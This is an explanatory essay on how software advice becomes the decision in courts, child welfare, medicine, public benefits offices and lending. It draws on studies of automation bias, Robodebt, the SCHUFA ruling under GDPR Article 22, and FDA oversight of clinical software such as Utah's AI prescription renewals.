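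The workers had two advantages over the bail judges. They had heard the caller, and they could open the public records that the tool searched, so a worker might see a family's past case that the tool had missed. An omission like that is also easier to catch than a subtle misjudgement of risk. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and the researchers judged the workers against the corrected score, not against what later happened to the child. The results show that people can catch a faulty input, but not that they predict harm better than a properly working tool.

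Caseworkers can also disregard a score without checking it. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in another American county. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the tool gave too much weight to the past and lacked information about the family's circumstances, and they seldom changed their decision. They were not hostile to the tool in principle. Their explanation may often have been right, but they could give it for any family, so it doesn't help them identify which scores to distrust.

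### Drug alerts

Doctors override prescribing software far more often than judges override risk scores. In 2014 Karen Nanji and colleagues published a study of more than 150,000 medication alerts in outpatient practices in Massachusetts. Doctors had overridden about 53% of the alerts, and the researchers considered 53% of the overrides they sampled appropriate.

If every alert mattered equally, overriding these alerts would have been only slightly better than obeying them all, with 53 good decisions in every 100 instead of 47. But the results varied widely by type of alert. The researchers judged 92% of overrides appropriate for allergy warnings, often because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble, but only 12% for warnings about kidney function, like the one for gentamicin.

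The alerts date from around 2010, and hospitals have since changed their software, but the study still shows why a high override rate is hard to interpret. If a system gives many pointless warnings, a doctor is right to close most of them, but she may get so used to closing warnings that she closes the important ones too. A hospital could respond by removing the allergy warnings that doctors nearly always have good reason to ignore.

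### Doctors given wrong advice

Researchers can rarely tell from field studies which recommendations were wrong, so some plant the errors themselves. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time, and even the most experienced were right only about 46% of the time.

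Language models give advice in fluent prose, which could make errors harder to spot. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 physicians who had taken a course on using AI, along with ChatGPT recommendations they could consult. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. The trial had no group without advice, so some of the gap may come from lacking good advice in those three cases rather than from being misled by the errors.

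*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors learn to distrust a bad system when they see what happens to its patients. In two online experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as barely sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

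The labels had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each kind of patient.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Barely sensitive" patients | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
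| Experiment 1: given the drug | 89% | 56% | – |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 for both |
| Experiment 2: given the drug | 78% | 37% | – |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

Part of the problem is that following the labels limited what the physicians could learn. In the second experiment, the average physician treated 23 or 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 of them recover. Only six or seven patients went without the drug, too few to make it obvious that they did just as well. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the average physician also treated about 11 of the "barely sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, which allows a fair comparison, and still rated the useless drug at 47.

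Physicians with a more favourable view of AI were no more likely to follow the labels. It is unclear whether it mattered that the labels came from AI, since no group received the same labels from a human colleague. Vinas and colleagues found a similar pattern among members of the public in an earlier study.

They acknowledge that following the labels may have been sensible at first. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the patients, and nobody had told them that the system was unproven. In a clinic, they would have the patient's history and their own experience of the drug. This makes the results a poor guide to how often doctors follow bad advice in practice, but it doesn't explain why the physicians still misjudged the drug after 60 outcomes.

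Doctors seem to expect more of themselves. In 18 of the studies that *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* reviews, 64% to 86% of physicians and trainees said a doctor who disagreed with an AI system would rely on her own judgement or ask a senior colleague, though this assumes she notices a reason to disagree.

### What good overrides depend on

Private information is the best reason to override the system, but only if it is relevant. The Allegheny workers could see records that the tool had misread, and the better bail judges noticed facts that it had left out. The other judges had the same reports and mostly added noise. Before overriding, a professional might ask whether the system already accounts for her reason and, if it doesn't, whether that reason predicts the outcome.

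Good feedback has to show what would have happened if the professional had decided differently. A judge who jails a defendant never learns whether the defendant would have come back to court, and a doctor who treats everyone with a certain label never learns whether those patients would have recovered without treatment. The hiring managers in Hoffman's study probably heard little about the workers they had chosen, since they were unlikely to supervise them. The physicians in Vinas's study got prompt feedback and still went wrong, so prompt feedback is not enough by itself.

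Finding a reason to override also takes time. A doctor can close a drug alert in a second, but to check whether it is right, she may have to open the laboratory results and read back through the notes. Someone in a hurry will tend to do whatever takes the fewest clicks, which can mean accepting the advice in one system and dismissing it in another.

Finally, **the risk of blame** can lead people to follow advice that has not persuaded them. If a judge releases someone against the algorithm's recommendation and he commits a violent crime, she may face more blame than if the algorithm had recommended release. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks the recommendation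 changed the consequences judges would face for certain decisions, rather than giving them new information about the defendant.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and missed court dates and new arrests changed little. So although accountability can reduce automation bias in experiments, public pressure may instead push professionals towards the decision that is easiest to defend.

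### Explanations, confidence scores and answering first

Designers have tried to help people rely on a system only when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that directly measured whether people did so. The designers' changes helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Only two of the 22 tested people with relevant expertise, so the studies are weak evidence about professionals.

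Explanations are the most popular remedy. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 medical studies and reports that explanations can increase clinicians' trust, including their trust in incorrect advice. This is unsurprising because a system can produce a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. An explanation is more useful if it points to something the reader can check. If the gentamicin warning includes the date of the blood test, a doctor can see at once that the result is a month old.

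*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment with 208 online workers. Participants saw an AI system's verdict on a claim and could open the two documents it was based on. They found these documents the most useful source, whether or not the verdict was right, but used them less when the system also gave a written explanation. A good summary may save time, but it can also discourage people from looking at the evidence.

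A confidence score can help only if it is lower when the system is wrong. Even then, the professional has to know how to use it. A doctor who sees "60% confident" beside a diagnosis should still accept it if her own guess would be right only half the time. Warren and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which signs of uncertainty made people less likely to accept wrong answers. In Vaccaro's synthesis, however, showing the AI's confidence did not measurably change how well people and AI performed together.

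Another remedy is to make professionals commit to an answer before they see the system's advice. In *Nothing works without the doctor*, an interview study of physicians who had tried a decision-support system, a large proportion preferred to complete their own assessment and then use the system to question it. Answering first should reduce automation bias because the doctor has to examine the case herself, but it may also make her defend a wrong answer. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose that accountants record their own estimate first. They warn that an early mistake can become an anchor, and they have not yet tested whether the method improves judgement.

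Fogliato and colleagues describe the results of such experiments as mixed. In Liu's review and Everett's trial, clinicians tended to do better when they did not have to answer first. Much depends on how accurate the system is. If a doctor and a system disagree about 30 patients and the system is right about 20 of them, anything that only makes the doctor more stubborn will usually do harm. A useful remedy has to help her recognise the ten patients the system is wrong about.

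Answering first also leaves a record, which lets an employer see how often each person changes a right answer to a wrong one or a wrong answer to a right one. The employer could use the record for training, much as *Do as AI say*, a 2021 experiment with physicians, suggests showing new users test cases that bring out a system's strengths and weaknesses. An employer that wanted to let only the best people override would need a great many cases to identify them. The bail judges averaged about 600 cases each, and Angelova and colleagues still could not reliably identify the better 10%.

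## How does advice become the decision in public offices and lending?

The judges, doctors and call workers in the override studies could all reject the system's advice. In some offices, staff have lost that power or kept it only formally, although nobody proposed taking it away. The Dutch student-grants office is a well-documented case. At first, its officials knew many applicants personally and sometimes phoned them to ask how their studies were going, but by 2000 most students dealt only with a computer.

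### Three kinds of office

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes three kinds of public agency. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official considers the applicant's situation, interprets the rules and decides. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official works through a computer that determines which facts she enters and, increasingly, the outcome. In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer handles routine cases from start to finish, and an official looks at one only if the citizen objects.

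The grants office moved through all three in about 35 years.

| Period | What officials did | What the computer did |
|---|---|---|
| Until the mid-1960s | Judged ability and need, and set the amount | Nothing |
| Mid-1960s to about 1980 | Judged applications by increasingly standard methods | Stored records, printed decisions, then took over parts of the assessment |
| Early 1980s | Accepted or rejected the computer's proposal | Proposed the decision |
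| From 1986 | Typed in forms and heard objections | Made and printed the decision |
| From the late 1990s | Maintained the system and heard objections | Took data from students and other agencies, and decided |

Automating one step forced the office to standardise the steps before it. To print decision letters from a template, staff had to sort decisions into categories. Once they had categories, they could assess more cases by a standard method, and that method determined which facts the form should ask for. Officials had less and less discretion to use other facts they thought mattered.

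By the early 1980s officials "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's decision, though they were still responsible for each one. A new law in 1986 set out the assessment in detail, and the reorganised agency had no role for officials who decided applications. So the computer's output settled most decisions several years before officials lost their formal authority. Bovens and Zouridis point out that politicians had approved the new rules and paid for the computers, but never openly debated whether they wanted the result.

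There would have been good reasons to want a computer to decide student grants. Officials had once given a girl a smaller grant than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Another time, the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that the student could pay for his own education. A computer that uses only parental income to set grants can't take sewing or a car into account.

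An automated system also can't take into account a good reason that the form leaves out. Before 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let him off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. Under the new system, a camera photographs the number plate and a central agency's computer sends the fine. Everyone caught at 15 kilometres an hour over the limit owes the same amount. A driver can appeal to the prosecutor, but few do, and according to Bovens and Zouridis, the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

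Discretion in these offices moved to the people who wrote and configured the software, who had to decide what a vague term in the law meant before the computer could apply it. In the grants system, designers built in a reading of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. A designer's misreading affects every applicant until someone changes the program, whereas an official's affects only her own cases. Bovens and Zouridis therefore want agencies to publish their decision trees, and parliaments to review how designers have translated the law. They also recommend hardship clauses, which let an official depart from the rules in an unusual case.

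Bovens and Zouridis take their two examples from large agencies that apply detailed if-then rules to thousands of similar cases, and they leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing could change in the same way. They also cite research by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that decisions complied with the law more often when an expert system fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the system covered only part of the problem and officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis suggest that this may make the screen-level office the worst of the three. If so, an agency that automates gradually out of caution may spend years in the most error-prone arrangement.

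### How it happens without an order

Ordinary management decisions can together turn advice into the decision, as in this invented example of a housing-benefit office. Its officers spend 30 minutes on each application, so each officer finishes 14 in a seven-hour day. The office then buys software that recommends an award.

To save typing, the designers fill in the recommended amount by default. An officer who agrees can check the file and click "confirm" in 10 minutes. The auditors want to know why officers sometimes award a different amount, so the office requires a written reason for every departure, but not for agreeing. A departure now takes 40 minutes.

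After a few months, managers notice that the quickest officers finish 40 cases a day, and they make that the target. An officer who accepts the software's advice in all 40 cases uses 400 of the day's 420 minutes. Rejecting the advice takes 30 minutes longer per case, so the remaining 20 minutes allow two rejections every three days, or one in every 60 cases. If the software is wrong in one case in 20, officers who meet the target can correct at most a third of its errors.

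Two years later, the supplier designs a new version. The records show that officers change fewer than 2% of recommendations, so the supplier removes the confirmation step, and awards go out automatically unless the applicant appeals. This moves the system from level 5 to level 7 or higher on the ten-step scale of automation. Neither the auditors, who wanted accountability, nor the managers, who wanted shorter queues, set out to let software decide who gets housing benefit.

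The supplier mistakenly treated the 2% as evidence of how often officers disagreed with the software. The target would have kept the figure below 2% even if they had disagreed far more often. A low rate could also mean that the software is very good. To find out, the office could give officers a random sample of applications without the recommendation or the target, then compare their decisions with the software's.

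Researchers have mostly observed these steps one at a time. By the early 1980s, the Dutch officials were at the step of confirming decisions with a click, and they lost that step in 1986. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval for some departures from the system's advice. Much like having to give a written reason, this makes disagreeing harder than agreeing.

### Automated mortgage underwriting

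When American mortgage lenders adopted software advice, they had a stronger incentive to follow it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created, buy mortgages from lenders, so a lender wants to know in advance whether they will accept a loan. An underwriter used to find this out by comparing the application, credit report, payslips and property valuation with the companies' written guidelines.

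In 1995 both companies released programs that did much of this work. A lender entered an application into Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter, which combined it with the borrower's credit record. Within minutes the program recommended either approving the loan or referring it to a person, and showed whether the loan was of a type Fannie Mae would buy. It also listed the documents the lender had to collect.

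The human underwriter still decided the referred cases. For approved loans, she mainly checked whether the information was true, for example whether the payslips matched the stated income and whether the valuation was believable. The lender could still turn down a borrower the program had approved. But if the program approved a loan and the data were accurate, Fannie Mae largely gave up its right to complain later that the borrower had been a bad risk. The program's approval therefore protected the lender more than an underwriter's own judgement, for which the lender remained responsible.

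The programs also approved different people. Suppose a couple's monthly debt payments, including the new mortgage, would take $2,100 of their $5,000 income. That is 42%, above a common guideline limit of 36%, so an underwriter would have needed to justify an exception. A program could approve them if they had a good credit history and a large deposit. The economists Christopher Foote, Lara Loewenstein and Paul Willen studied mortgage lending from 1985 to 2015 and found that the ratio of debt to income added little to the programs' predictions of default. Automated underwriting therefore allowed higher ratios than the old guidelines had, which helped raise home ownership. The economists think it may also have allowed the housing boom of the 2000s to grow, by making it easier for borrowers and lenders to act on their optimism about house prices.

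In 2002 Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn compared Freddie Mac's program with human underwriters on loans the company had already bought. The underwriters would have approved about half of the loans and the program nearly nine in ten, yet the program predicted defaults more accurately. The researchers worked for Freddie Mac, which had an interest in the result. Their sample also excluded applicants whom lenders had rejected, much as the bail data lacked outcomes for defendants whom judges had jailed.

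A later experiment with car loans avoids some of these problems. Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams studied a lender that randomly assigned about 140,000 applications to human or automated underwriting. Loans underwritten automatically earned about 10% more profit and had a default rate about 7% lower. This agrees with Meehl's literature, as expected, because underwriting consists largely of predicting an outcome from facts in a file.

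The effect on jobs is harder to measure. Each underwriter could handle more loans, but lenders also made far more loans in 2003 than in 1995 because millions of people refinanced as interest rates fell. Lenders then cut staff heavily after 2006, when the housing market collapsed. Industry employment totals mostly reflect these swings, so they can't show how many underwriters the software displaced.

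### Robodebt

Mortgage software left a person to check the income figures. Australia's Robodebt scheme removed a similar human check from a task that depended on it. In this case, the government ordered the change to save money.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, while the tax office holds figures for the whole year. The Department of Human Services had long compared the two sets of records to find people who might have been overpaid. A mismatch prompted an officer to look at the case and contact the recipient, and the officer could also ask the employer for payslips.

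The department began piloting the new scheme in 2015 and put the process online the following year. The online system automatically sent letters asking recipients to explain the mismatch themselves. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that were sometimes years old, the system divided the annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight, and a recipient loses 50 cents of it for every dollar she earns above $100. (Both figures are simplified.) A student is on a shop's books all year. She works full-time for the first 13 fortnights, earns $2,000 in each, and claims nothing. For the other 13 she has no shifts, so she correctly reports no income and receives $500 a fortnight. The tax office sees annual earnings of $26,000, which the system averages:

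average income = $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

benefit the system allows = $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50

false debt = 13 × ($500 − $50) = $5,850

She owes nothing. The calculation would be correct if she had earned $1,000 every fortnight, but people with steady full-time wages seldom claim unemployment benefit. Peter Whiteford, a social-policy researcher who wrote a report for the official inquiry, adds in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that averaging is especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

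The error was in the formula, and an officer who averaged income by hand would have produced the same debt. Services Australia, the agency that now pays these benefits, says the scheme's first version was called the PAYG Manual Intervention Process. Automation greatly increased the number of people affected. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that by Christmas 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, about as many cases as its staff had previously handled in a year. Automation also meant that nobody had to look at the student's file before the letter went out. An officer who looked might have noticed that she had stopped claiming whenever she had work.

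Recipients could dispute a debt, so in principle a person still handled the exceptions. But Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that did not explain how the debt had arisen and, at times, gave no telephone number. The department received so many inquiries that it had to hire temporary staff, who lacked the expertise to deal with them. A system that relies on citizens to report its mistakes will miss many of them if citizens can't identify them.

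The government kept the scheme going for about three years after heavy public criticism began, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the financial regulator APRA. In November 2019 it stopped raising debts based on averaging alone. A Federal Court judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an independent inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It found that the department's use of averaging produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating income. Holmes called it a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. Before the scheme began, government lawyers had advised that averaging in this way would require a change in the law, but the proposal to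 cabinet omitted this advice. A human check on each case might have caught many false debts, but the officials who designed the scheme already had reason to know the method was unlawful.

### When does a credit score count as a decision?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation might argue that the article doesn't apply because an employee approves the computer's output or another company acts on it.

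SCHUFA, a German credit agency, took the second position. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known in court as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, refused to reveal which factors it used and how it weighted them. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

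The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) disagreed in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA ruling. The court held that Article 22 applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA calculated its score automatically, and banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The court concluded that when a lender draws strongly on such a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

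The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had counted as making a decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score. She could have asked the bank, but a bank generally doesn't have that information.

The ruling does not ban credit scores outright. An automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract, if national or EU law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. National Law Review's *CJEU Rules GDPR Prohibition on Automated Decision-Making Applies to Credit Scoring* explains that the judges left the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

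Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, notes that the result rests on a factual finding about how banks behave, which the CJEU took from the German court. The same score could therefore be an automated decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does. If the second bank studies the accounts of everyone with a low score and lends to a third of them, the score probably no longer plays the "determining role" that the judges described, even though SCHUFA has changed nothing. The ruling gives no percentage at which this happens.

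A bank that sees only a number can't judge whether SCHUFA calculated it sensibly, so it would have a weak defence if it said that it considers every score and finds most of them sensible. The same defence would be stronger for a benefits officer who has the whole file and time to read it. The ruling concerned a score passed from one company to another, so it leaves open how much checking within a single office would take a decision outside Article 22.

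In February 2025 the CJEU decided a related Austrian case, in which a mobile-phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The judges held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, it has to show the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

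### Attempts to loosen Article 22

Britain kept the GDPR as national law when it left the EU, and has since relaxed its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if the organisation informs people and lets them contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

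The European Commission proposed its own changes in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, both objected that the Commission wanted to move away from a general ban on automated decisions. The ban has an exception for decisions that are "necessary" for a contract, and the dispute is largely about what counts as necessary. On a strict reading, a bank can't use the exception if an employee could assess the loan instead. The Commission's text would allow the bank to use it anyway. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy officer at EDRi, argues in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026) that a company could then justify automation by building its business around it.

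The member states' governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, have been more cautious about changing the article's structure. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes an April 2026 compromise text that kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions. But an accompanying recital, which guides how courts read the article, adopted the looser view of necessity. This view would make it easier for a bank with plenty of competent underwriters to let software decide loans without them, although applicants could still ask for a person to intervene.

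The Council agreed its negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026. Talks with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 and the SCHUFA test still apply in the EU until the two institutions adopt a final text.

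## How does a medical aid come to act without a doctor?

Medicine has generally been slower than lenders and benefit offices to let software make decisions, but a few medical programs now do work that used to need a doctor's approval. The change has been most gradual in breast screening, where software began by prompting radiologists and now replaces a radiologist in some clinics.

### Marks on a mammogram

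In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, approved ImageChecker, the first program for detecting possible cancers on mammograms. The radiologist read the X-ray as usual and then displayed the software's marks on suspicious spots. She was supposed to look again at the marked spots, but not to dismiss a spot she had found suspicious because the software hadn't marked it.

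The software looked promising in a study that Linda Warren Burhenne and colleagues published in 2000. Radiologists reviewed earlier mammograms of women who were later diagnosed with cancer. They found 115 cancers that should have prompted a recall at the time, and the software marked 89 of them.

But the software also marked a lot of healthy tissue. Suppose that five of 1,000 women have cancer, and that the software marks four of the cancers and two harmless spots per woman. The radiologist then sees 2,000 false marks and four true ones, or 500 false marks for every true one, and the software doesn't help her tell them apart.

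Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid extra for the software, and by 2008 radiologists used it on about three-quarters of the screening mammograms it covered. Two large studies did not find the benefit that early work had suggested. Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported in 2007 that clinics that adopted the software recalled more healthy women and did about 20% more biopsies, without clearly finding more cancers. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared about 496,000 mammograms read with the software to 130,000 read without it, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms in both groups. Neither study was randomised, but together they covered about a million mammograms.

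### Replacing one of two readers

In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, so software can replace one of them while the other still reads the scan. Newer software, trained on large collections of mammograms, can also score a whole examination for cancer risk.

MASAI, a Swedish trial led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, tested using AI scores to set how many radiologists read each mammogram. Between 2021 and 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and they still decided whether to recall each woman.

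If one woman in ten has a score of 10, the saving is easy to work out:

readings per 1,000 women = 900 × 1 + 100 × 2 = 1,100, instead of 2,000

That is 45% fewer readings, and the trial's actual reduction was 44%. Radiologists in the AI group also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0, with almost the same rate of false alarms.

Finding more cancers at screening isn't clearly a benefit, because some would never have made the woman ill. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. The team reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group. The true effect could plausibly be from 35% fewer to 18% more, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more. The trial therefore shows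 that reading with AI is not much worse than double reading, but it doesn't show that using AI prevents interval cancers.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 were probably cancers that the next screening would have caught, and some may have been harmless. Results from later screening rounds should help to separate the two.

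In the MASAI trial, a radiologist looked at every scan. Karin Dembrower and colleagues came closer to testing the software alone, in a 2023 study of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the scans, and radiologists then discussed any scan that at least one of the three had flagged. Two radiologists together found 250 cancers, one radiologist with the AI found 261, and the AI as the only first reader found 246. With the AI as the only first reader, radiologists would still make the final decision about the women it flagged, but nobody would look at the other women's scans.

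Practice varies between countries, and within Sweden between regions. The Stockholm hospital replaced one of its two readers with AI in 2023. The Copenhagen region moved low-risk scans to a single reader in November 2021, before MASAI had reported any results. England has kept two human readers while it runs a trial, announced in 2025, that is meant to include nearly 700,000 women. American clinics normally use one radiologist, so the same software has no second reading to replace there and mostly assists the only reader.

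### Software that gives the result itself

Diabetes can damage the retina without early symptoms, so patients need regular eye examinations, but many miss them. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first system to screen for this damage without a doctor interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes, and the software then refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

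Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company that makes the system, and his colleagues tested it on 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. They had agreed with the FDA beforehand that the software must detect more than 85% of patients with significant damage and correctly clear more than 82.5% of the others. It detected 87.2% and cleared 90.7%. The trial compared the software's results with those of a specialist centre that graded more detailed images, so it measured more than whether the software agreed with a local doctor.

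About one patient in eight with significant eye damage would still be told to come back in a year, but a patient who never has an eye examination is worse off. A later randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes found that everyone offered the AI test on the spot completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye doctor had an examination within six months. A system can help patients who would otherwise go unexamined, even if it is less accurate than a specialist. The AI test does not authorise treatment, though, and a specialist examines everyone it refers.

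UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025, adjusts insulin doses within limits set by a clinician. Suppose she sets a target of 80 to 130 for the patient's morning blood sugar, dose changes of two units at a time and a maximum of 40 units a day. If the patient takes 20 units and his readings average 160, the software tells him to take 22. It might change his dose several times before she sees him again, without her approving each change.

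The idea came out of work at Stanford, where Ashwin Nayak and colleagues tested a voice assistant that adjusted insulin in this way. In their 2023 trial of 32 patients, 81% of those using the assistant had their blood sugar under control after eight weeks, compared with 25% of those receiving ordinary care. The gain is large, but 32 patients are too few to show how often a rare and dangerous error, such as a severe overdose, would happen.

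### When does software count as advice?

The FDA regulates these systems as medical devices, but a law that Congress passed in 2016 exempts much decision-support software. To qualify, the maker must intend the software to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
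3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Mammography software fails the first criterion, however well it explains its results. The gentamicin warning can meet all four criteria if it shows the kidney result and the dosing rule it is based on. If the gentamicin software lowers the dose without the doctor, the exemption does not cover it, because it is no longer just making a recommendation to her.

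The fourth criterion matters most for whether advice becomes the decision. It is also the hardest for a large machine-learned model to meet, because a doctor who can see which factors the model used may still not know why it weighed them as it did. To meet the criterion, a maker must design the software so that doctors can check the advice, but does not have to show that doctors in a busy clinic actually check it.

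In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on single recommendations. Its 2022 guidance generally treated software as a device if it named one specific treatment instead of offering a list of options. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software may still legally be a device, and the agency could change its policy again. A doctor has to choose from a list but can accept a single recommendation with one click, so the change makes it easier to sell software higher on the ten-step scale without FDA review.

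The agency still takes a stricter view of urgent decisions. An alarm that warns of a stroke falls outside the exemption because a doctor who must act within minutes has no time to review the basis of the advice.

Once the FDA has authorised a device, its maker usually wants to improve it. A **predetermined change control plan** lets the maker do so without a new application for each upgrade. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the maker can later make any change that stays within it. For example, a retinal-screening company might plan to add a new camera if the software still detects at least 85% of damaged eyes in a test on 500 patients.

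The plan can't be used to give the device a new purpose, so a maker would normally have to apply again to remove the doctor from a system designed to advise her. An upgrade can still change her part in the decision in ways that a test of the software alone would not reveal. If she has learned that the old version misses small tumours, the new one may miss something else while she is still watching for small tumours.

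### Utah's prescription renewals

Doctronic, which runs an online AI health assistant, did not go through the FDA. Patients use its software to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written, so the software does more than advise professionals. But the FDA told reporters that the matter was outside its remit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the agency had signalled that it did not plan to intervene. That left oversight to the state of Utah, which has an office that can waive state rules for companies testing AI.

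The patient proves his identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy records, and the patient answers questions about side effects, other drugs and changes in health. The software then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids. At launch the company charged $4 for each renewal.

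The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms, which cover 192 drugs and have three phases. Although the agreement is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025.

| Phase | Patients | Doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
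| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after it has taken effect |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals |

The software does the same work in all three phases. In phase 1 a doctor can stop a bad renewal. In phase 2 she can only try to reach the patient before he takes the pills, and in phase 3 she will probably never see his case.

Becker's reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each of the nine classes of drug, or 2,250 in all, but the signed agreement requires reviews for only 250 patients in total. With 192 drugs on the list, that is little more than one patient per drug, so the software could reach phase 2 without a doctor having checked a single renewal of some of them. Even if none of the 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 80.

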